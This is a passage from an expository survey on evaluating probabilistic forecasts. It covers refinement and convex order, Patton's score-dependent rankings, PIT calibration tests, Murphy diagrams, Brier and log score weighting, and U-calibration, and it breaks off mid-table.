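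For calibrated forecasters, this ordering measures refinement. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) illustrates the two extremes with an example adapted from DeGroot and Fienberg. One forecaster states the long-run frequency of rain every day, while the other states only 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first is the least refined forecaster possible and the second is the most refined.

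Users don't all agree on how to rank many of the pairs in between. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One calibrated forecaster says 0% on a quarter of the days and 67% on the rest, and another says 100% on a quarter and 33% on the rest. Users can again pay for cover against rain, which otherwise causes them a loss of 1. The table shows their average losses.

| Forecaster | Cover costs 0.2 | Cover costs 0.8 |
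|---|---|---|
| Says 0% or 67% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Says 33% or 100% | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The first forecaster can identify some days when rain is impossible, which helps users who would otherwise buy cover every day because it is cheap. The second can identify some days when rain is certain, which helps users who would otherwise never buy it. Users can therefore disagree about which forecaster is better even though neither has made an error.

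In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) measure such disagreement by the largest payoff advantage that one forecaster can give over another in any decision problem, scaled so that no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between rain and no rain. For calibrated forecasters, this advantage is twice the largest gap between the integrals of the two cumulative distributions of stated probabilities. In the example above, each forecaster's largest advantage over the other is 1/6.

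Foster and Hart found that if a forecaster's calibration error is small under the quadratic score, it is small under every bounded proper score. This doesn't hold for refinement, so a forecaster can match a rival's refinement under the quadratic score and still fall short under another. When forecasters are well calibrated, the choice of score therefore matters mostly through refinement.

### A little miscalibration can be harmless

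A forecaster with much better information can make some errors and still satisfy every user. In an example from Feng and colleagues, it rains half the time and one forecaster always says 50%. A second forecaster says 100% on 99% of rainy days and 0% on 99% of dry days. On the remaining days, he says 49% when the true chance of rain is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. He is slightly miscalibrated, but every user does at least as well with him as with the first forecaster, because his gains on the days he predicts with certainty far outweigh the harm on the others.

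They then describe a forecaster who says 99% whenever it rains and 1% whenever it doesn't, and wrongly claim that some users would do better with a constant 50%. This forecaster's figure always lies between 50% and the truth, so by the mixture result no user loses by switching to it from 50%. Their own formula also gives the constant forecast no advantage in any decision problem.

The example works if the error goes the other way. Suppose a forecaster says 100% when the true chance is 99%, and 0% when it is 1%. A user whose cover costs 0.995 buys it on half of all days and suffers an uncovered loss of 1 on a few others, for an average loss of 0.5025. With a constant forecast of 50%, she would never buy cover and would lose 0.5 on average. The difference is tiny, but it rules out agreement among all users. A forecaster who has good information but is too sure of it can leave some users worse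 off than a forecaster who has none.

### Convex order for forecasts of the mean

Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, extended DeGroot and Fienberg's result from probabilities to forecasts of any mean. Under mild conditions, the scoring functions that are consistent for the mean are those of the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where x is the forecast and φ is a convex function. Choosing φ(z) = z² gives squared error. A mean forecast X is auto-calibrated if the average outcome, on the occasions when the forecast takes a given value, equals that value. In symbols, E(Y | X) = X.

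For such a forecast the last term averages to zero, which leaves

E[S(X, Y)] = E[φ(Y)] − E[φ(X)].

The first term is the same for all forecasters, so A does at least as well as B under all of these scoring functions exactly when E[φ(X_A)] ≥ E[φ(X_B)] for every convex φ. X_A is then greater than X_B in convex order, which roughly means that A's forecasts are more spread out. More spread is better among calibrated forecasts, because a calibrated forecast can differ from the long-run average only when the forecaster has a reason.

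In Krüger and Ziegel's example, the outcome is the sum of four independent terms, Y = Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃ + Z₄, all with the same distribution and mean zero. Forecaster A knows the first two terms and forecasts Z₁ + Z₂. Forecaster B knows the third and forecasts Z₃. Neither has any of the other's information, yet A dominates B, meaning that A's expected score is at least as good as B's under every consistent scoring function for the mean. For example, if each term has variance 1, A's expected squared error is 2 and B's is 3.

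We can see why by adding a third forecaster who knows only Z₁. His forecasts have the same relationship to the outcome as B's, so he gets the same expected score as B under any scoring function. A knows Z₁ and more, so A beats him and therefore also beats B. Nested information always produces convex order, but convex order can also arise when the two forecasters share no information.

The theorem covers means, not whole densities. For yes-or-no outcomes this makes no difference, because the mean is the probability of a yes and that determines the entire distribution. In the four-term example, A's full density also dominates B's, because the comparison with the imaginary forecaster works for densities too. But convex order among the means doesn't guarantee that one forecaster's full density dominates the other's.

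Suppose a daily return equals M + Vε, where M is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, V is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and ε is standard normal. All three are independent. One forecaster knows M and the other knows V, and both issue correct densities. Users who need the mean do better with the forecaster who knows M, because the other forecasts a mean of zero every day. But an investor who loses 1 if the return falls below −4, and can insure against that loss for 0.03, does better with the forecaster who knows V. The forecaster who knows M puts her risk at 3.3% or 6.1%, so she would buy insurance every day and pay 0.03. With the forecaster who knows V, she would buy it only on days when V is 3, and her average loss, including premiums, would be about 0.015.

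Even for calibrated means, convex order is hard to satisfy. A larger variance of the forecasts is necessary but not sufficient, except in special cases such as normally distributed forecasts with the same mean. For positive quantities, analysts can check the condition with Lorenz curves, which economists use to graph income inequality. Forecaster A dominates if A's curve never rises above forecaster B's. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) describes curves that do not cross as very rare in practice. For curves that cross once, it derives a weaker form of agreement that covers a smaller class of losses.

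### Three ways for agreement to fail

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) sets out conditions under which the choice of score doesn't matter. One forecaster's information must contain the other's and lead to a different forecast. Both models must be correctly specified for what they forecast. And neither forecast may contain estimation error, which arises when a forecaster estimates a model's parameters from limited data.

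If all three conditions hold, the ranking by one strictly proper score is also the ranking by every proper score, because the winner must be the better-informed forecaster, who does best under all of them. Patton proved the same for forecasts of means and quantiles, using consistent scoring functions. He then showed by example that the ranking can depend on the score if any one condition fails.

Most of his examples use forecasts of a mean x and a family of losses with a parameter a:

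L(x, y) = (2/a²)(e^(ay) − e^(ax)) − (2/a)e^(ax)(y − x).

As *a* approaches zero, this becomes squared error. When *a* is positive, the loss is larger for errors at high values than for errors at low values, and larger for forecasting too high than for forecasting too low. When *a* is negative, both patterns reverse. The mean is still the best report under every member of the family. Since these losses also give proper scores for densities, the examples are relevant to densities as well.

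To isolate misspecification, Patton used a series in which each value depends on the previous five. One forecaster predicts that the latest value will repeat, and another predicts the average of the latest two. Both rules are wrong, and neither involves estimation. Repeating the latest value has the lower expected loss when a is near zero, and the average does better when a is further from zero in either direction.

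To examine estimation error, he compared two models of the same series, one with two lags and one with the correct five, each fitted to the latest 36 observations. The larger model has the right form but three more coefficients to estimate. Over 10,000 simulated values, the larger model had the lower average loss when a was near zero, but the smaller model did better when a was more than about 0.4 away from zero.

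### The crisis signal

Patton's example of separate information has an outcome with three parts. An ordinary influence adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, a crisis subtracts 5 with probability 5%, and noise adds a draw from N(0, 1). The local forecaster sees the ordinary influence and forecasts 0.75 or −1.25. The crisis forecaster sees whether a crisis is coming and forecasts 0 or −5. Both make the best possible use of what they know. Patton's formulas give these expected losses:

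| Loss parameter a | Local forecaster | Crisis forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.72 | 3.46 |
| 0 (squared error) | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 2.12 |

Patton describes the ranking as reversing at a = 0. It does reverse, but by his own formulas it does so near a = 0.12, so the crisis forecaster also wins under squared error.

Two users with ordinary decisions disagree in the same way about which forecaster is better. Suppose a contract pays Y and the first user can buy it for 0.1. Using the local forecast, she buys when it is 0.75 and gains 0.325 on average. The crisis forecast never exceeds 0.1, so if she uses it she never buys and gains nothing. The second user is offered 2 to take on the same contract. The local forecast never falls below −2, so if he uses it he always accepts and gains 1.75 on average. Using the crisis forecast, he refuses when it is below −2, which raises his average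 gain to 1.90.

The crisis forecasts have the larger variance, 1.19 against 1, so they do better on squared error, but they aren't larger in convex order. If both sets of forecasts had been normal, the larger variance would have made the crisis forecasts larger in convex order too. The local forecaster is informative about everyday variation and the crisis forecaster about rare disasters, so which is more useful depends on what the user has at stake.

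### Reversal between two density forecasts

Patton's simulation of density forecasts imitates daily stock returns. Their volatility changes over time, and their shocks come from a left-skewed distribution, so large losses are more likely than equally large gains. One forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated from the latest 100 returns. The other issues the empirical distribution of the same 100 returns, giving each a probability of 1%.

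The normal forecast requires estimating only one quantity, but its shape is wrong. The empirical distribution can take any shape, but it is a rough estimate, especially in the tails, where it depends on a few days. Both forecasters use the same 100 returns, so neither has more information.

Patton scored them with a weighted version of the CRPS, which multiplies the squared gap at each threshold z by

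ω(z) = λΦ(z) + (1 − λ)(1 − Φ(z)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With λ = 0 most of the weight goes to the left tail, and with λ = 1 most goes to the right. With λ = 0.5 all thresholds count equally, and the score is half the ordinary CRPS. Every score in this family is strictly proper.

Over 10,000 simulated days, the normal forecast had the lower average score for λ above about 0.25, and therefore under the ordinary CRPS. The empirical distribution had the lower average score for λ below that value. The normal forecast's shape is most harmful in the long left tail, and this error outweighs the roughness of the empirical distribution only when the score gives that tail enough weight. A risk manager worried about losses could therefore reject the forecast that an evaluator using the standard score would choose. Patton also found a reversal in a simulation of quantile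 forecasts.

### Forecasts of US inflation

Real forecasters are likely to break all three conditions, because inflation is hard to model, the record is short, and forecasters follow different sources. Evaluators often can't check the conditions. Tsyplakov points out that an evaluator who doesn't know what information a forecaster had can't verify that the forecast was ideal given that information. The evaluator can test only whether the forecast is calibrated given the forecast itself and what the evaluator knows.

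Patton compared one-year forecasts of US consumer price inflation from two surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys economists for its Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the University of Michigan surveys consumers. For each survey, he used the median answer in each of 136 quarters, from the third quarter of 1982 to the second quarter of 2016. He treated the answers as forecasts of the mean and scored them with the family of losses above, for values of a between −1 and 1, and with a second family that also includes squared error.

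The professionals had the lower average loss when a was below about 0.5, and the consumers had the lower loss above that. Under squared error, the professionals' lead was very small. The two surveys had almost the same average forecast, 3.16%, compared with actual inflation of 2.76%, but the professionals' forecasts varied nearly twice as much.

A few quarters may account for much of the reversal at high a. The highest professional forecast was 8.06%, while inflation never exceeded 6.26% in the sample, so that forecast was at least 1.8 points too high. It adds at least 3.3 to the professionals' total loss under squared error. With a = 0.5 it adds at least 138, which raises their average loss over all 136 quarters by about 1.

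Patton also compared three members of the professional survey, known only by number, in pairs. Each comparison used the quarters in which both members took part.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Professionals and consumers | Professionals better for a below about 0.5, consumers better above |
| Forecasters 20 and 506 | 20 better for a below zero, 506 better above |
| Forecasters 506 and 510 | 510 better for every loss tried |

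Forecaster 20 tended to predict higher inflation than forecaster 506, averaging 3.43% against 1.64% over all their forecasts. Users hurt more by underestimates should therefore prefer forecaster 20, and those hurt more by overestimates should prefer forecaster 506. Their order switches at a = 0, which is squared error, so the two are practically tied under that loss. The third pair shows that real forecasters can keep the same order over a wide range of losses, though Patton tried only two families of loss functions. A Murphy diagram, which plots average loss against users' decision thresholds, could check the others.

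The study reports no significance tests, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. One-year forecasts made every quarter also overlap, and 136 quarters contain only 34 separate years. The inflation data are consistent with the theory, but the simulations, where Patton chose how the data were generated, are much stronger evidence that rankings reverse. He concludes that a survey should announce the exact loss in advance.

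### Flawed forecasts that may still have an order

When Patton's conditions fail, users may disagree, but they don't always. Krüger and Ziegel found several situations in which one flawed mean forecast dominates another. In one, both forecasters start from the same information and report the correct mean plus an error. If the errors are symmetric around zero and carry no information about the outcome, the forecaster whose errors tend to be smaller ranks higher under every consistent scoring function for the mean. This can happen when two people estimate the same linear model and one uses a more precise method.

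In another case, forecasts A and B are each jointly normal with the outcome, and both vary too much to be calibrated. A then dominates B if it varies no more than B and its covariance with the outcome is at least as high.

Krüger and Ziegel applied this to another measure of US inflation, the GDP deflator, from 1984 to 2018. They compared the professional survey with two simple rules, one repeating the latest available figure and the other averaging the last four. For the current quarter, the survey's forecasts had a lower standard deviation than the first rule's (0.92 against 1.16) but a higher covariance with actual inflation (0.76 against 0.63). In six of the ten comparisons (five forecast horizons for each rule), the estimates met a sufficient condition for the survey to dominate. Statistical tests didn't reject dominance in any of those six, but with fewer than 140 quarters of data,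 a test can easily miss a reversal that affects only some users.

They had much more data on the volatility of the Dow Jones index, with 3,580 daily forecasts from 2004 to 2018. One model used the VIX, a measure of expected volatility derived from option prices, and the other used the size of past returns. Both sets of forecasts looked calibrated. The VIX forecasts explained 64% of the variation in measured volatility, compared with 48% for the others, and appeared to be larger in convex order. The tests rejected dominance by the model based on past returns but did not reject dominance by the VIX model. Users who need the mean of log volatility would therefore plausibly all prefer the VIX forecasts, even though neither model's information contains the other's.

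## Can forecasts be compared when the user's loss is unknown?

A weather service cannot ask every user how much they would lose from a flooded cellar or a needless precaution. It wouldn't need to if one forecast were at least as good as the others for every user, but few forecasts are. Statisticians have found four ways to evaluate forecasts without knowing users' losses: test whether a forecast is correct, compare forecasts for every user at once, average over users, or limit what any user can lose by trusting the forecast.

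### Testing whether a forecast is correct

The true density serves every user, so Diebold and colleagues proposed testing whether a series of forecasts equals it. Their test uses the probability integral transform,

z = F(y),

which is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. If the forecast for the drive to the airport is N(40, 5²) and the drive takes 50 minutes, z is 0.977.

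When the forecast is correct, z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. F is then the true cumulative distribution, so for any u between 0 and 1,

Pr(F(Y) ≤ u) = Pr(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u.

When the forecast is wrong, the density of z at F(y) is f(y)/p(y), the true density divided by the forecast density. If the drive actually follows N(40, 10²), this ratio is one half at 40 minutes, so a histogram of z over many trips would be half as high in the middle as it should be. Each outer tenth would contain 26% of the trips. Peaks at both ends suggest that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump in the middle that they are too wide, and a slope that they are too high or too low.

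For correct one-step forecasts, the z values are also independent. The joint density of a series of outcomes is the product of each day's density given the days before it. Changing from outcomes to z values divides each of these factors by that day's forecast density. If every forecast is correct, every ratio is 1, so the joint density of the z values is also 1, which makes them independent and uniform. Forecasts made two days ahead overlap, so neighbouring z values can be correlated even when the forecasts are correct. For these forecasts, Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the z values into two series, each containing every second value, and testing each series separately.

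A formal test of uniformity can reject a forecast without showing what is wrong with it. "Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management" therefore favors histograms, along with plots of the correlation between z values on different days. It also plots the correlation between squared deviations of z from its mean on different days, to look for neglected changes in volatility.

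They tried this on 8,000 simulated daily returns with changing volatility and shocks that had fatter tails than a normal distribution. They used the first 4,000 returns to estimate the models and the rest to evaluate four forecasts.

| Forecast | Histogram of z | Dependence between days |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) every day | Hump in the middle and peaks at both ends | Strong in the squared deviations |
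| One fixed distribution, estimated from the first half | Almost flat | Strong in the squared deviations |
| Changing volatility, normal shocks | Slight hump and slight peaks | None visible |
| Changing volatility, correct type of shocks | Flat | None visible |

The fixed distribution has a nearly perfect histogram because its shape is right on average, but the histogram alone does not show that the distribution is too wide on calm days and too narrow on turbulent ones. On 4,298 daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index from 1979 to 1995, a model with changing volatility and normal shocks again left a slight hump and slight peaks, which shocks with fatter tails reduced a little.

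The method can also help repair a forecast. If the z values are independent but not uniform, multiplying the forecast density at y by the density of z at F(y) gives the true density. An evaluator has to estimate the density of z from past forecasts, so a correction based on a short record may make the forecast worse.

### Why passing the test doesn't rank forecasts

Two forecasts can both pass the test and still differ in value. In the example of the road with quiet and busy days, suppose that busy days come at random. A forecaster who knows which kind of day it is produces uniform, independent z values. So does a forecaster who issues the same equal mixture of the quiet-day and busy-day distributions every day, because that mixture is correct for someone who knows only past travel times. The driver loses about a quarter less per trip with the first forecast, but the test cannot distinguish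 the two with any amount of data.

A forecast that fails a calibration test can also be more useful than one that passes. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compares three forecasts of the Value-at-Risk of a stock index future, meaning the 1% quantile of its daily return, from 2008 to the start of 2022. One model used price movements within the day to predict volatility, a second used only daily returns, and the third method, historical simulation, took the 1% quantile of returns over the previous 250 trading days. The paper's calibration test, which is for quantiles rather than whole densities, checks whether a linear adjustment of the forecasts would improve them.

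| Forecast | p-value of the calibration test | Average quantile loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with intraday prices | 0.003 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |
| Model with daily returns | 0.006 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| Historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |

The test rejects both models and passes historical simulation, which has by far the worst loss. Miscalibration is how much the linear adjustment would reduce the loss. Discrimination is how much the adjusted forecast improves on the best constant forecast, so higher is better. Historical simulation is well calibrated, but it barely distinguishes dangerous days from safe ones because its 250-day window reacts slowly to a crisis. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration tests could reject the best forecast and accept the worst.

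A rejection shows that some user could do better with a different density, but it doesn't show how many users are affected or how much they lose. Given a long enough record, a test will reject a forecast for an error too small to matter to anyone. The test is most useful to a forecaster who wants to know what to fix. An evaluator choosing between two flawed forecasts has to compare their losses instead.

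### Checking every user at once

There are infinitely many proper scores, but for a yes-or-no event an evaluator can check them all by looking at one simple kind of user. Take the rain user from the earlier examples, who pays c for cover when the stated chance q exceeds c. Compare her with someone who knows in advance whether it will rain. Her extra loss is the elementary score S_c(q, o), where o is 1 if it rains and 0 if not:

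- c, if it stays dry and q > c, because she paid for nothing;
- 1 − c, if it rains and q ≤ c, because she lost 1 when she could have paid c;
- 0 otherwise.

Apart from technicalities, every proper score for a single event is a weighted sum of these,

S(q, o) = ∫ S_c(q, o) h(c) dc,

where the weights h(c) are never negative. If one forecast does at least as well as another for every c, it therefore does so under every proper score. Statisticians have known this since the 1960s.

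Ehm and colleagues proved similar mixture theorems for forecasts of quantiles and means. The simple user of a mean forecast x can buy an uncertain return y for a price θ, and buys if x exceeds θ. She goes wrong only when the price lies between the forecast and the outcome, and her elementary score is then the distance |y − θ|. The theorem for means comes from the formula for consistent scoring functions. If φ is smooth, integration by parts gives

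φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) = ∫ₓ^y (y − θ) φ″(θ) dθ.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of elementary scores. The weight on price θ is φ″(θ), which is never negative because φ is convex. Squared error weights all prices equally. Patton's family of losses, under which the ranking of the inflation surveys changed with *a*, gives price θ a weight proportional to e^(aθ). When *a* is positive, users who face higher prices get more weight.

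For a quantile, the simple user decides whether to bet that the outcome will exceed θ. If the stake is 10 and a winning bet pays out 100, she should bet whenever the chance of winning is above 10%, which means whenever the 90% quantile exceeds θ. Other odds correspond to other quantiles. Quantile loss adds up the elementary scores with equal weight on every θ.

### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average elementary score against c for events, or against θ for means and quantiles. Ehm and colleagues named it after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who used similar plots in the 1970s. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster dominates the second in that sample. Testing this takes finitely many checks. For events and means, the difference between two curves is a straight line between neighbouring forecast values, so checking both sides of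 each forecast value is enough.

They used the diagram to compare two sets of forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters ending in mid-2014. One set came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the other from a statistical model that used the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. Both gave the probability that the economy would shrink in the current quarter. The survey had the lower curve at every threshold, so in this sample it beat the model under every proper score. One likely reason is that the surveyed economists had seen news from that quarter that the model didn't use.

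The sample may not represent future quarters, so they added a 95% confidence band around the difference between the curves. The band excluded zero only at low values of c. The data are therefore strong evidence that the survey is better for users who take precautions at a small risk of recession, but weaker evidence that it is better for everyone else. Each band also applies to only one threshold, so if an evaluator looks at many thresholds, some bands may well exclude zero by chance even when the two forecasters are equally good. To conclude that one forecast dominates, an evaluator needs a test that covers all thresholds together. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) describes how to construct such tests and extends the method to Expected Shortfall, the average outcome in the tail beyond the Value-at-Risk.

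### When the curves cross

If two curves cross, at least two proper scores rank the forecasts differently. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram from artificial data, designed to resemble an online forecasting survey, in which ten forecasters each gave probabilities for 21 events. Only three of the 45 pairs of forecasters had the same order under every proper score.

The curves also crossed for the professional and consumer inflation surveys that Patton had compared. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were closer to the high inflation rates before 1992. The confidence bands were wide and included zero everywhere, so the crossing may be due to chance. Dimitriadis and Puke later split the scores into components and found that the two surveys were similarly calibrated, but the professionals were significantly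 better at telling high inflation from low, even though the overall scores didn't differ significantly.

Crossing curves can still help a user who knows her threshold. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) compares the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's official thunderstorm forecasts with the automated forecasts that its meteorologists edit to produce them. The forecasts covered tropical waters in the summer of 2022–23. For the next day, the official forecast was worse than the automated one for users who act at a threshold between 22% and 29%, and as good or better at all other thresholds.

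The meteorologists caused the dip by often cutting higher probabilities to just under 30%. They did this to stay consistent with a separate outlook for emergency services, which labels thunderstorms "possible" below about 30% and "likely" above that. The cuts helped users who act at 30% or more, because the automated system gave high probabilities too often, but harmed those who act just below 30%. The official forecast had the better Brier score overall, so an evaluator who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

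For whole densities, an evaluator can draw a Murphy diagram for each event "the outcome is at most x", or one for each quantile. But even if one forecast is better in all of them, some users may do better with the other. In the earlier example, the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecasts are N(0.5, 1) and N(1, 1). For every x, the probability under N(0.5, 1) lies between the true probability and the one under N(1, 1), so N(0.5, 1) is at least as good in every diagram. The same holds for every quantile. Yet the user who could insure against an outcome between 0 and 1 did better with N(1, 1), because her decision depends on two thresholds at once and no single diagram covers such a decision.

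Dominance across all diagrams is good evidence for users who care about one threshold or one quantile, but it doesn't cover everyone, and the diagrams can't easily be extended to the remaining users. Ehm and colleagues point to results in convex analysis showing that, with three or more possible outcomes, the basic scores are too numerous to form a simple family. Every proper score has basic scores arbitrarily close to it.

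### Averaging over users

An evaluator who needs a complete ranking can add up the elementary scores, but must then decide how much each user counts. Every proper score for an event already contains such a decision. If each threshold c gets a weight of 2, the total is q² when it stays dry and (1 − q)² when it rains:

∫₀^q 2c dc = q² and ∫_q¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − q)².

This is the Brier score, which therefore weights all thresholds equally. If c gets a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) instead, the result is the log score:

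∫₀^q 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − q) and ∫_q¹ 1/c dc = −ln q.

The log score gives a weight of 4 to a user with c = 0.5, 21 to one with c = 0.05, and 101 to one with c = 0.01. It therefore favors forecasts that suit users who act on very small risks or only when they are nearly certain.

This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.3. A wrong forecast q changes decisions only for users whose c lies between q and 0.3, and each of them loses |0.3 − c| on average by relying on it. The table shows the sum of these losses under each of the two sets of weights. Each total is the forecast's expected score minus the expected score of the true probability.

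| Forecast | Users it harms | Excess Brier score | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | c from 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.0625 | 0.324 |
| 0.2 | c from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.0100 | 0.028 |
| 0.6 | c from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.0900 | 0.184 |

The Brier score ranks the forecast of 0.05 above the forecast of 0.6, and the log score reverses that order. The forecast of 0.6 is further from the truth and harms a wider range of users. But the forecast of 0.05 does most of its harm to users with low thresholds, who count for much more under the log score than under the Brier score. Each ranking is right for a different mix of users.

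The forecast of 0.2 is nearer the truth than 0.05 and on the same side of it, so no user does worse with 0.2. Any set of weights ranks 0.2 higher, or ties the two if no weight falls between them. The forecast of 0.2 also does much better than 0.6 on both the Brier and log scores, but these two forecasts lie on opposite sides of the truth, and a user with c = 0.25 does better with 0.6. Agreement between the Brier and log scores is therefore not evidence that all users would agree.

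An evaluator who knows roughly who the users are can choose the weights directly. Loveday and colleagues recommend choosing a score this way. Some of the weight might go at about 10% and 30%, where the categories in the Bureau's outlooks change. The weights have to reflect how much is at stake for users as well as how many use each threshold, because the loss from rain without cover was set to 1 for everyone above.

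The CRPS does the same for whole densities, giving equal weight to every event "the outcome is at most x" and, for each event, to every c. Most evaluators who use the CRPS or the log score probably don't choose them for their weights, but their choice still determines how much each user's losses count.

### Limiting every user's regret

The fourth approach is to study whether a forecaster can protect all users without knowing their loss functions. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider a forecaster who gives a probability of rain on each of T days, and they make no assumptions about how the weather arises. Their benchmark is a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of rain, which is known only at the end. A user's regret is her total loss with the actual forecasts minus her total loss with the constant one. The U-calibration error is the largest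 regret under any proper score with values between −1 and 1.

A good average score doesn't guarantee a low U-calibration error. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, it rains on half the days and the forecaster always says 0% or 100%, correctly on 80% of both wet and dry days. The average Brier score is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. But a user who can avoid a loss of 1 by paying c = 0.1 does better with the constant forecast. With it, she pays every day and loses 0.1 per day. With the other forecasts, she pays on only half the days, but it rains on a fifth of the rest, so she loses an average of 0.15 per day. The same is true for any user whose c is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, for every bounded proper score, a forecaster can match the benchmark on that score and still leave some user with regret that grows in proportion to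 the number of days, T.

To keep everyone's regret low, the forecaster must keep it low for all the simple rain users at once. This is nearly enough, because when losses are on the same scale, any user with a bounded loss has at most twice the largest regret among the rain users.

Using the frequency of rain so far as each day's forecast isn't good enough. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, and a user guesses rain when the stated chance is above 50% and dry otherwise. After each wet day the frequency is above 50%, so she guesses rain, but the next day is dry. After each dry day it is exactly 50%, so she guesses dry, but the next day is wet. She is wrong every day from the second onward, while a constant guess would be right half the time.

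Kleinberg and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to the frequency so far and cutting off the result at 0 and 1. The noise makes each user's action random. They chose its distribution so that every rain user takes each action with the same probability as under Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that favors actions that have done well in the past. Hedge limits regret for a user whose losses it knows, so matching its probabilities for every rain user lets a single noisy forecast limit regret for all of them.

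The expected U-calibration error of this method grows no faster than a constant times √T. The regret per day therefore shrinks towards zero, and its guaranteed limit halves when the number of days quadruples. No method can achieve a better rate for all users.

### How U-calibration differs from calibration

Ordinary calibration is enough for low regret. Kleinberg and colleagues measure calibration error by comparing the expected and actual number of wet days for each probability the forecaster used, then adding up the differences. No user with a bounded loss has regret greater than four times this error.

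But calibration is not necessary, as another of their examples shows. Suppose it rains every day for the first half of the period and never again. Each day the forecaster announces the frequency of rain so far, which is 100% throughout the first half and then falls gradually to 50%. These forecasts are badly calibrated, because the stated chance of rain is at least 50% throughout the dry second half. Yet over a long period, they are exactly as good for every user as a constant forecast of 50%.

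We can check this with a user whose c is 0.7. If the forecast is always 50%, she never pays and loses 1 on half the days, an average of 0.5 per day. With the actual forecasts, she pays 0.7 a day until the frequency falls to 70%, about 71% of the way through the period, so her average loss is also 0.5 per day. The result is the same for any c above 0.5, and users with a lower c pay every day under both forecasts.

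In hindsight, it rained only when the forecast was 100%, so she would have saved 0.15 per day by ignoring every lower forecast. U-calibration doesn't protect her from missing such a pattern, but Foster and Hart's result on users who reinterpret forecasts shows that calibration does.

A bound on swap regret gives an intermediate guarantee. Swap regret measures how much a user could have reduced her loss by replacing one of her actions with another every time she took it. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives a method that limits the growth of swap regret to a rate of √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for all users of yes-or-no forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues think the stronger guarantees matter most when the outcome depends on an opponent who could exploit the user's habits. They find it less obvious what calibration adds for weather forecasts.

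Full calibration is harder to achieve. Its error must grow at least as fast as T^0.528 in the worst case, and for more than two decades the best known method guaranteed only T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues improved on that rate in 2025, and Zhang (2026) did so with an efficient method in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*. The improvement is small so far. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) proves an exponent of about 0.6629, compared with 0.6667 before and 0.5 for U-calibration.

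### Later improvements and remaining gaps

Kleinberg and colleagues also gave a method for forecasts with K possible outcomes, with a limit on expected regret proportional to K√T. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024), in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, reduced this to √(KT) by changing the distribution of the noise, and proved that no method can do better in general. Both limits apply to each user's expected regret separately. The limit for yes-or-no events is stronger because it covers whichever user turns out to be worst off.

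The noise that protects users with sharp thresholds can increase regret for others. Under the Brier score, announcing the average outcome so far gives regret that grows only like log T. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* that the original method can't match this rate. If it never rains, the method still announces a 100% chance of rain with a probability of at least 12% on each day from the second to roughly the √T-th, which alone makes the regret grow like √T. Their method adds noise whose variance on day t is roughly proportional to 1/t. It achieves log T regret for smooth scores such as the Brier score and, apart from logarithmic factors, keeps the √T rate for all other bounded scores.

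These guarantees cover only a finite number of outcomes, so applying them to density forecasts of rainfall or returns would require dividing the range into bins, and the guaranteed limit grows with the number of bins. They also require bounded losses, which excludes the log score. The original method sometimes gives a probability of 0% or 100%, and a single mistake at those values makes the log score infinite.

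U-calibration gives a guarantee about a single forecaster, but it doesn't rank forecasters against each other. If it rains on half the days, a forecaster who always says 50% has a U-calibration error of zero. So does one who predicts every day perfectly, although every rain user does better with the perfect forecasts. The forecaster who is right on 80% of days has a large U-calibration error, but users with c between 0.2 and 0.8 do better with those forecasts than with a constant 50%. To choose between these two, an evaluator has to compare their Murphy curves. Switching from the constant forecast to the 80%-accurate one lowers the average daily loss by 0.15 for a user with c = 0.5, but raises it by almost 0.10 for users with c close to 0 or 1.

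## Why do likelihood and the continuous ranked probability score disagree?

An evaluator who wants one number for each density forecast usually chooses the log score or the CRPS. The two scores ranked Muli and Omar, from the product-lifetime experiment, in opposite orders. A simpler example shows how such reversals arise. Suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1) and two forecasts have the correct mean but standard deviations that are wrong by a factor of two, 0.5 for the narrow forecast and 2 for the wide one. The table shows how far each forecast's expected score exceeds that of the true distribution.

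| Excess expected score | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.807 | 0.318 |
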